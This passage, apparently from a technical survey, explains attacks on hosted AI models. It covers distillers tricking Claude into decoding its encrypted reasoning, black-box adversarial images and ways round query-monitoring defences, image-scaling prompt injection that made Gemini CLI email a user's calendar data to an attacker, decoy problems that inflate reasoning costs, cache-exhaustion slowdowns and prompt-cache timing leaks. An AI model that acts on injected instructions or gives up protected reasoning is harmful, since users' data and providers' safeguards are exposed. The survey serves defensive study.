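| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
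| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's share alone would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's doubts about the size of the February campaigns therefore do not apply here, but his point that copied data can be hard to use still does.

Some of the companies no longer needed to write prompts. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training. Customers who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's answers, and Anthropic received these customers' data, including live passwords from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service under another company's name that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign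 that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges. Because such requests come from people doing real work, searching for repetitive prompts is unlikely to find them.

The most valuable material was Claude's private reasoning. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning and gives it to the customer as a block to send back with the next request, so the model can continue where it stopped. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these blocks, opened a new conversation and persuaded Claude to turn them back into text. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Unlike ordinary distillation, which needs no flaw, this method exploited one that Anthropic could fix.

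### Defences and their costs

The fix, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, makes the interface check that a reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the interface returns an error or, if the developer chooses, drops the block. Anthropic first applied this check to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and then to all accounts using its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On those and some other models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the block, so a banned distiller cannot reuse saved blocks from a new account.

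Anthropic also runs classifiers that flag requests resembling distillation, and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. It bans whole networks when it can attribute them to one organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting about 90 to 99% less data. The figure refers to reasoning, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and anyone with an account it has not caught can still buy final answers. OpenAI's *Combatting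 adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers recovered reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

Anthropic's defenses also affect honest users. Anthropic says its classifier blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, but on a service with 100 million honest requests a day, a rate just below that would block nearly 100,000 of them daily. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Some developers had to rewrite software that edits or shortens earlier messages, and dropping the reasoning blocks instead can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic says it has also turned away significant revenue from distillers. It expects that it and the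 distillers will always be adapting to each other, and had not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the new measures.

The last kind of defence makes the outputs less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to spot such changes. If an alteration is subtle enough to escape those checks, a wrongly suspected customer cannot notice it either. In June, Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, drew attention to a related measure in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic blocks distillation attempts openly, but it said it would silently weaken the model's help with developing competing models, affecting about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher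 whom that system misjudged would get worse answers without being told.

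## Altered images that fool hosted vision models

The companies that queried Claude on a mass scale wanted good answers, but an attacker with the same kind of account may want the model to give a wrong one. A service that screens photographs for banned goods, or an assistant that reads web pages for a customer, acts on its model's interpretation of an image, so whoever supplies the image can try to control that interpretation. Some attackers alter the image too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the model misreads it. Others exploit services that shrink large images, so that the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees.

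### Estimating a gradient from answers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) defines the task for image classifiers. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. The attacker picks a target label and a limit ε, then searches for an image that the model gives the target label and whose numbers all lie within ε of the original's. With ε = 0.05, no colour value changes by more than about 13 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, is much easier.

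With white-box access, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how fast the target label's score rises as each colour value rises. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that raises the score, pulls back any value that has changed by more than ε, and repeats until the label changes. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers.

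The obvious way is to change one colour value at a time and watch the score. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so testing each value in both directions would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. The researchers changed all the values at once, at random, and used this estimate:

g = (1/(2nσ)) Σ uᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)]

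Here g is the estimated gradient, x is the current image, f is the score of the target label, and n is the number of random directions tried. Each direction uᵢ is a list with one random number per colour value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker moves a small distance σ along each direction, 0.001 in the paper. The bracket is the difference between the scores on either side of x. Dividing it by 2σ gives the slope of the score in that direction, and multiplying by uᵢ turns the slope into one number per colour value. Summing these results and dividing by n gives their average. Each direction takes two queries, so each estimate takes 2n queries.

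Suppose an image had only two colour values, and the score rose by 3 for each unit of the first and fell by 1 for each unit of the second. The slope along the direction (1, 1) is 2, which contributes (2, 2). The slope along (1, −1) is 4, which contributes (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), the true gradient. A real image has 268,203 values, so a few dozen directions give only a rough estimate. A rough estimate is enough because the attack uses only the sign of each number in it, and over many steps the random errors tend to cancel while the effect of the true slope accumulates. The researchers used 50 test images for each estimate, and the median attack needed 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

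### What scores and labels are worth

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a classifier that correctly labels 78% of a standard set of photographs. They gave each photograph a random target label and set ε at 0.05. When the classifier returned scores for all labels, 99.2% of the attacks succeeded.

Many services return less information. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, they can't see the target label's score at the start. The researchers therefore started with a picture that already had the target label and gradually changed it towards the original photograph, using the estimated gradient to keep the target label in the service's output. If the service returns no scores at all, the attacker can make one by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often it keeps the target label. The closer the image is to losing that label, the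 more often the noise changes it.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent a hosted classifier a small set of images and trained a substitute model on the labels it returned. They used the substitute's gradient to choose further images that would best reveal where the classifier's label changed. After a few rounds, they crafted adversarial examples on the substitute, whose weights they had, and sent them to the hosted classifier. The examples often fooled it too, because the two models had similar boundaries between labels. Adversarial examples that fool a second model in this way are said to transfer.

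| What the attacker sees | Goal | Largest change allowed | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of all labels | Chosen label | 0.05 | 11,550 per image (median) | 99.2% |
| Top label and its score | Chosen label | 0.05 | 49,624 per image (median) | 93.6% |
| Top label only | Chosen label | 0.05 | 2.7 million per image (median) | 90% |
| Labels, used to train a substitute | Any wrong label | 0.3 | 800 in total | 96.19% (Amazon), 88.94% (Google) |

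The first three rows come from Ilyas and colleagues, who tried the label-only attack on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The last row, from Papernot and colleagues, covers a much easier task, because the hosted models classified handwritten digits, the researchers had trained them in their own accounts, and the permitted change was six times as large. Against a third service, MetaMind, a substitute that classified only 81.20% of digits correctly still produced examples that fooled the service 84.24% of the time.

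Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack would have cost about $22 per image if the attacker could see every score, about $113 with only the top score, and about $6,500 with only labels. Hiding the scores therefore made the attack about 300 times as expensive, but nine in ten label-only attempts still succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same pattern when they copied models using only labels.

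Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service they had not built. It returned at most ten labels per image, with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and Google published no list of the possible labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and altered it until it looked like a picture of skiers, but the service still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They had to allow a change of 0.1, twice their laboratory limit, and they showed only this one image. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 170 steps and 20,000 queries.

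Transferring altered images from another model would have avoided those queries, but in 2018 this was unreliable for an attacker who wanted a particular label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred. An attacker who wanted a chosen label on a chosen photograph therefore had to send thousands of nearly identical images, which defenders could look for.

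### Watching for runs of similar queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed that a service store past queries to detect attacks in progress. Its system compared each new image with the same account's earlier ones and banned the account if the images were too similar. An attacker with many accounts, like the distillers who used proxy networks, could switch to another account after a ban and continue the attack.

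*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed this gap by comparing each query with earlier queries from all customers. It rounds the pixel values, hashes many overlapping stretches of the image, and keeps a small set of the hashes as a fingerprint. Changing a few pixels changes only a few hashes, so versions of the same photograph have nearly the same fingerprint, which unrelated photographs almost never do. If a new fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one, the service rejects the query. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries and cut their success to zero, even when the attacker continued after the first rejection. The service can delete its stored fingerprints every day or so, because an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

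Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, defeated this defense by learning from its refusals. The attacker first sends test images with different amounts of noise to find out how different two images must be for the service to answer both. This gives the smallest σ in the gradient formula that avoids refusals. The attacker then runs the usual attack with that σ and, when the service refuses a test image, draws another at random. A larger σ makes the gradient estimate less accurate, but still good enough for the attack.

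The success rate of Ilyas and colleagues' gradient attack against Blacklight rose from 0% to 99% on small photographs and to 100% on larger photographs and faces. The attack took an average of 10,551 queries on the larger photographs. Feng and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1 to $18 per attack. The ordinary attacks needed fewer than 25 accounts against the 2019 system that bans accounts, and one needed only two.

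Blacklight did better where the service also hid its scores. On the larger photographs, the two label-only attacks that aimed at a chosen label had a 50% success rate and took about 28,000 and 38,000 queries. This offers some protection, but an attacker who fails on one photograph can try another.

Feng and colleagues also tried making Blacklight stricter, and their attacks adapted. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains why a service that counts more images as similar catches more attacks but also refuses more honest customers. A customer who uploads successive frames of a video, for example, sends images as alike as an attacker's. The service could return a plausible wrong label instead of a refusal, so that attackers don't learn they were detected, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would then act on the wrong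 label.

### One query against current models

Query monitoring cannot stop an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere and sends it once. Li and colleagues set such attacks aside, partly because they seldom succeeded and partly because training a model on adversarial examples stopped them. Papernot and colleagues had found some support for the second reason. After they trained a digit classifier on altered digits, transferred examples fooled it only 1.31% of the time if the changes used in training were as large as the attacker's. The rate was 38.54% if the training changes were half as large as the attacker's.

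Attackers no longer need to train a substitute model from a hosted service's answers. Commercial assistants now use vision-language models, in which an encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features, that a language model processes along with the user's text. Many of these models use encoders similar to CLIP, whose weights are public, so attackers can download several substitutes. They pick a target image, then alter the original, within a set limit on how much it may change, until the public encoders give it features close to the target's.

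Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, did this with several encoders at once and a limit of 16/255, slightly higher than Ilyas and colleagues used. Their method matches parts of the two images as well as the whole. It also varies the brightness and colour of the altered image during the search, so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. In August 2026 they tested it on five commercial models with 1,000 image pairs each, asking each model to describe the altered image in at most 25 words. The attack succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of the pairs for three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7% across the five models, compared with 45.2% for the best previous method.

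These rates depend on what counts as success. GPT-4o scored the similarity between the descriptions of the altered image and the target from 0 to 1, and Jia and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as success, which means roughly that the two share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, a similar attack succeeded 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini models. An attacker can therefore often make a model misidentify the main subject, which would be enough to get a banned product past a filter, but can seldom make it describe one particular scene.

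The altered images also work outside the programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested some in the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three described an altered panda as a dog. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) applied the technique to agents that have to respect a price limit. Its examples fooled GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time when made on one public model, and 41% to 45% of the time when made on two or more. In a preliminary test, its attack succeeded on 82% of attempts against a CLIP encoder but on only 39% to 52% against three other encoders, so a provider whose encoder differs from the public ones is probably a harder target.

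Newer models are not reliably safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered images and their captions together, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against the newer Claude 4.7.

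A provider can also clean each image before passing it to the model. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on six slightly older commercial models. Without cleaning, their attack fooled these models 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered this only to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and the best learned filter lowered it to 58.7%. The attack images were not tuned to get past any of these filters, so an attacker who did tune them would probably do better.

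### Pictures that change when the service shrinks them

In each of these attacks, the model misreads the same picture that the user sees. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security consultancy Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes services that give the model a different picture. Many systems shrink large images to reduce processing, and an attacker can prepare an image in which a line of text appears only in the smaller copy.

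The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour sampling, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Reducing an image from 1024 × 1024 to 256 × 256 keeps every fourth pixel across and down, or one in 16. An attacker who alters only those pixels can control the model's entire input, while a person looking at the full image sees mainly the pixels that will be discarded.

Bilinear and bicubic sampling, the other common methods, blend neighbouring pixels. Bicubic sampling computes each new pixel from the 16 nearest its position, but weights some much more heavily than others. The attacker has less freedom than with nearest-neighbour sampling, but the hidden picture can still dominate the copy. Averaging all the pixels in a block equally removes the attacker's advantage. If a block of 16 pixels has a brightness of 200 and an attacker sets one of them to 0, nearest-neighbour sampling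 may return 0 for the whole block, while the average is 187.5. The attacker can't change the average much without visibly changing the block.

Researchers knew about image-scaling attacks years before language models read images. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the attack with nearest-neighbour sampling and called the pixels that do not affect the scaled image "camouflaging regions". *Decamouflage* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues with a practical attack on the scaling functions of widely used machine-learning software. Their attack could turn a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf when it was scaled for the classifier. Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to the unequal treatment of pixels during scaling. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) used the attack to hide tampered images in training data. The attack needs no knowledge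 of the model, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it would work even on a model immune to adversarial examples, because the model correctly recognises the scaled picture it receives.

Trail of Bits extended the attack by hiding instructions in the image. An altered image can make a classifier give a wrong label, but an assistant may also act on the text it reads. This is called prompt injection, where a model follows text in its input material as a command. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, after connecting it to Zapier, a service that lets software operate other applications. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but the reduced copy contained instructions, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking.

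The researchers also succeeded against Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (an assistant from another company), and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so even a careful user would not have seen the shrunken one the model received. Each system shrank images in its own way, so the researchers had to work out each method from the distortions it left in test patterns. They released Anamorpher, a program for studying such images.

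An attacker who can see the model's replies can succeed more often. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) had a program adjust its images according to the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report success on 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for images prepared without feedback. Other preparation steps, such as audio conversion, can also hide instructions, according to Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk on the Trail of Bits work.

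### Google's answer and the defences

According to the podcast Daily Security Review, Google argued that the attack needs non-default settings, such as automatic approval of the assistant's actions. Trail of Bits wrote that it had used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, and that this configuration turns on automatic approval. Both can be true, since Google's program and the connection a user adds to it have separate defaults. Google's point matters for the theft of the calendar data, which would have failed if the assistant had asked for approval first. It does not affect the mismatch between the two pictures, which Trail of Bits found in several products that did not involve Zapier.

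The academic literature favours safer ways of shrinking images. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that anti-aliasing, which smooths an image before sampling it, removed the attack completely but reduced performance by a couple of percent. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* lists area scaling, the block average described above, as another option. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of scaling method, because image-scaling attacks are not limited to the three common methods.

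Later work supports that caution. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to draw textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, in which the coarse pattern of light and dark spells out an instruction. Shrinking the scene blurs the fine texture and leaves the letters. The attack does not depend on skipped pixels, so averaging is unlikely to help. The commercial models they tested mostly failed to report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it at 64 × 64, and the attack met both conditions in 58.75% of cases on average. The researchers did not test whether people would notice the letters at full size.

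The effect also depends on shrinking the image drastically. Success fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 and to 5.60% at 336 × 336, so this version poses little threat to a service that keeps images reasonably large. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, that checks whether an image yields the same content at several sizes. It cut success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attackers had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the clean images in the comparison.

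Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. A service that does transform an image should show the user the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that browses the web by itself may load hundreds of images that no person sees. For such agents, the more important recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. Zhao and colleagues found that web agents noticed the hidden instructions more often in their images, but acted as the attacker wanted only about 4% of the time. At that rate, an agent that visits thousands of pages a day would still give an attacker many chances, and asking for confirmation would stop harmful actions only if the user read the request before agreeing.

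## Inputs that make a model expensive to run

Some attackers want a model to use a great deal of computing and don't mind if its answer is correct, unlike those who alter an image to make the model answer wrongly. Providers are right to assume that the computing a request uses is bounded, but the bound is often many times what an ordinary request uses.

### Why one request costs more than another

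A language model does more computation when its input has more tokens, and a tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which typically becomes four tokens. With one letter mistyped it becomes seven, and a string of the same length made of letters and slashes becomes 16, one per character. An attacker can therefore quadruple the number of tokens without typing more characters.

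Output length usually matters more, because each additional output token needs its own decode pass. Most of a reasoning model's output can be intermediate steps that the customer never sees. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these hidden reasoning tokens still take up space in the context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once), and customers pay for them. A reply in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example in which OpenAI bills 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer as about 3,300 output tokens.

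For a customer who pays by the token, the price of a request is therefore:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) lists GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that averaged 60 tokens and drew an average of 17,096 output tokens from ten other models. At GPT-5.5 Pro's prices, such a puzzle would cost 0.4 cents to read and $4.62 to answer.

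An attacker who pays by the token would pay that $4.62 themselves, so the attack makes more sense if somebody else bears the cost. The provider bears it if the attacker has a flat subscription, and an application's developer bears it if the application sends the attacker's text to a model. Other users of the same GPU may also have to wait longer.

### The first sponge examples

Sponge examples, a term from Shumailov and colleagues, are inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. One of their methods for finding them, which needs no knowledge of the model, starts with a pool of random texts, measures how long the model takes on each, keeps the slowest tenth, splices and mutates those, and repeats. On the researchers' own hardware, sponge examples made some language models use about 30 times as much time and energy as ordinary text. The best attacks on image classifiers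 raised estimated energy use by only 1% to 3%, because these models do nearly the same arithmetic for every picture.

The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure Translator service. They limited each input to 50 characters and evolved a pool of 500 texts for 50 rounds. The slowest text took about 6 seconds, against an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold slowdown is far larger than any in the laboratory tests. Part of it may come from caching that sped up the ordinary translations, since the researchers suspected that Azure cached translations and a millisecond is very fast for running a translation model. They notified Microsoft, and the two groups added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is run by MITRE, an American non-profit.

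The study assumed that the server processed one input at a time and did not limit requests. With continuous batching, a long request no longer blocks all the requests queued behind it. But reasoning models have made long outputs harder to recognise as abnormal. A translation should be roughly as long as its source, but a one-line question may legitimately need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Decoy problems that a developer pays for

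Kumar and colleagues attacked applications that read outside material, such as chatbots that search the web and coding agents that work on downloaded code. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page or file and never contacts the application. The application passes the decoy to the model along with a user's question, and the model solves it before answering. The user sees a normal answer, and the developer pays for the extra reasoning.

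The best decoy problems are not necessarily the ones people find hard. Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but 21,080 on Sudoku puzzles. Kumar and colleagues think models reason longest when a task has many small steps that the models can check and redo. Most of their decoys were Markov decision processes, which involve states and rewards whose long-run values take many rounds of arithmetic to work out. They had a language model propose variations on the decoy and kept the ones that used the most reasoning tokens. They also gave the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it, such as an instruction to insert the word "true" into its answer if a computed value exceeded 7.

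The researchers tested a version of the attack that needs no knowledge of the user's question on nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. It usually added about 330 input tokens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, it multiplied reasoning tokens by 13 to 46. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point for eight of the models and fell from 100% to 90% for Grok. On FreshQA, which uses whole web pages, the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 3 to 13, and accuracy rose or fell by at most five points.

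The 46-fold figure is for OpenAI's o1, which used 160 reasoning tokens on a normal SQuAD question and 7,440 under attack. Across all five kinds of task, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack. The ratio varies by task mainly because normal questions needed different amounts of reasoning, so the developer's loss is better described as roughly 7,000 extra tokens per question. At GPT-5.5 Pro's prices, the SQuAD question would cost about 6 cents normally and $2.05 under attack.

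The effect varied more among coding agents. Decoys in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task, multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 for Claude Code, 4.3 for Codex and 12.7 for OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. The programs they wrote still passed all their tests. Newer models were not more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. *CODE* (2026) applies a similar idea to the document collections that companies connect to their models.

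Developers may struggle to find the cause of a larger bill because they can see how many tokens the model used but not the hidden text that would reveal the decoy.

### Subscriptions and the provider's costs

Subscription plans such as ChatGPT Plus charge a fixed fee, and providers mainly limit the number of requests, so a subscriber pays no more for prompts that are expensive to run. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write such prompts. To score each prompt, they trained a small predictor that estimated the length of the target model's reasoning from its internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. Scoring by running the target model would have become slower as the prompts improved, going from 23 to 191 seconds per prompt in their test.

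The resulting puzzles look like ordinary questions. With each puzzle limited to 256 tokens, the ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens in response, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens, Gemini 3 averaged 21,646 and Claude 4.5 averaged 24,701. A defense that combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that checked the prompts and the start of the answers caught only 1.6% of the attacks on one open model.

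*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds about 20 tokens to an ordinary question to make the model doubt and keep rechecking its work. On a small reasoning model, this made answers to school mathematics problems 31.5 times as long, from about 420 to 13,350 tokens. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many answers were cut off at the length limit. A version that needs no access to the weights made the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro write about 12 times as much on the same kind of problem. On three harder benchmarks, the model wrote only 2.5 to 3.2 times as much, because difficult tasks already make it reason at length.

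### Making other users wait

An attacker can delay a server's other users without exploiting a software fault. Liu and colleagues simulated a server in which 10% of requests were malicious and answers could run to 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled half as many ordinary requests per minute. However, the simulated server processed one request at a time, whereas engines such as vLLM process several at once.

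Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long outputs alone do little harm to other users of vLLM. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were malicious, continuous batching limited the increase in ordinary users' wait for their first token to about 3% to 5.7%.

This protection fails when the GPU runs out of memory for the KV cache. Wang and colleagues first filled the cache with requests that produce long answers. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so a request at the head of the queue that needs more memory than is free delays all the requests behind it, even those that would fit. Once the cache was nearly full, the researchers sent cheaper requests to push it over the limit. The engine then evicted running requests and had to recompute or reload their caches later, so a few extra tokens from the attacker could force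 the server to repeat its work on thousands.

An attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the timing of their own answers. Each decode pass reads the caches of all running requests, so tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills. The attack raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on another. At the token prices the researchers assumed, each run cost the attacker less than a dollar. Careful timing did not always help. On a third model, the version with plain-text prompts caused a wait of 5.31 seconds, compared with 13.29 seconds for an existing attack sent on a fixed schedule.

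These experiments used small models on one GPU. When the researchers spread a model over more GPUs without changing the attack, four GPUs greatly reduced the delays and eight neutralised the attack. A large provider is probably a harder target because it runs many copies of a model, and the attacker would have to fill several of them.

### What limits cut off

Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the resources that ordinary inputs use before deployment and stopping any request that exceeds a threshold. This suits translation, where few honest requests need a very long output, better than it suits reasoning models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 18,136 tokens on mathematics competition problems and 21,538 on the attack puzzles, so a cap of 16,000 tokens would cut off many of the competition answers along with the attacks. Even with a cap of 4,000 tokens,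 malicious requests took 27.4% of the computing time in the simulation.

A developer who knows what an application is for can set a tighter cap. For questions like those in SQuAD, a cap of 2,000 tokens would be more than ten times what o1 normally needs, and would cut the bill for an attacked question from $2.05 to about 57 cents. But the model would use all 2,000 tokens on the decoy, so the user would get no answer.

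Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, because the attacker in their setting controls only the documents. A hard question would still get a large budget, but a short question about a complicated document, such as why a program crashes, might get too small a one. This method also gives no protection when the attacker writes the question.

Developers can also clean documents before the model reads them. Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the decoys. Paraphrasing the documents with a language model worked better. It cut reasoning under the general attack from about six times the normal amount to half the normal amount, but decoys tailored to a particular document still raised reasoning to 1.5 times normal. Accuracy with paraphrasing was 10 to 20 points lower than without an attack, but this is uncertain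 because the model scored higher under the undefended attack than in normal operation in the same test. Paraphrasing also adds a model call for every document.

Limits on the number of requests don't address attacks that make each request expensive. Miao and colleagues tested various defences on a simulated service, with these results:

| Condition | Requests running at once | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
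|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Request limit per user | 16.4 | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Spending cap, attacker with one account | 13.2 | 33.3 ms | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, attacker with many accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 ms | 45.8 |
| Output cap | 6.2 | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
| Ending some requests early | 26.0 | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |
| Prioritising requests | 15.6 | 27.0 ms | 56.3 |

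Miao and colleagues conclude that none of these defences is sufficient, but that depends on whether the victim is the provider or its other users. Prioritising requests did almost nothing to reduce the provider's load, yet it restored most of the first-token speed for other users. Even without a defence, the attack delayed the first token by only 18 milliseconds, which no user would notice. Early termination failed while the output cap worked, which is hard to explain because both shorten requests. The difference may be due to how this particular server ended them.

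Quotas would work better for providers if they counted tokens instead of requests. An attacker who opened more paid accounts would then pay for more of the computing they used, although attackers could still exploit free accounts. Honest subscribers with hard problems would reach the limit sooner, but they could buy more tokens.

To reduce other users' waiting time, Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how much of the KV cache each customer can hold across all their accounts. The engine can also let small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit, or divide its capacity evenly among customers. Under strict fairness, however, a customer with a very long document may wait indefinitely while the engine keeps admitting shorter requests.

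## Reading other users' prompts from response times and packet sizes

An attacker can also use response times to learn what other customers are asking. If customers share a prompt cache, the engine answers sooner when someone else has recently sent the same opening text. The attacker can therefore send a text, time the reply, and learn whether another customer recently sent it. A competitor with a suspected copy of a company's confidential chatbot instructions could use this to check whether they are genuine and in use.

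### Testing 17 providers for shared caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. The tests limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to the first token.

A server can reuse work only for text that matches an earlier prompt from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. After processing "The quick brown fox jumps", it can reuse its work on the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but none of its work for "A quick brown fox jumps".

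The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, with each letter counting as one token. Two such prompts have less than a 10⁻²⁵ chance of sharing their first 15 letters, so a new one always misses the cache. To produce a hit, a "victim" account sent a random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The researchers timed 250 attempted hits and 250 misses in random order and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

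D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within t seconds. If 80% of the attempted hits and 10% of the misses arrived within 50 milliseconds, the gap at 50 milliseconds would be 0.7. Without caching, the two sets of times should look alike, and any gap would be due to chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the probability of such a large gap arising by chance was below one in 100 million. They tested two requests from the same account, then two accounts in one organisation, then accounts in different organisations. Each test on the chat models cost at most $8.44.

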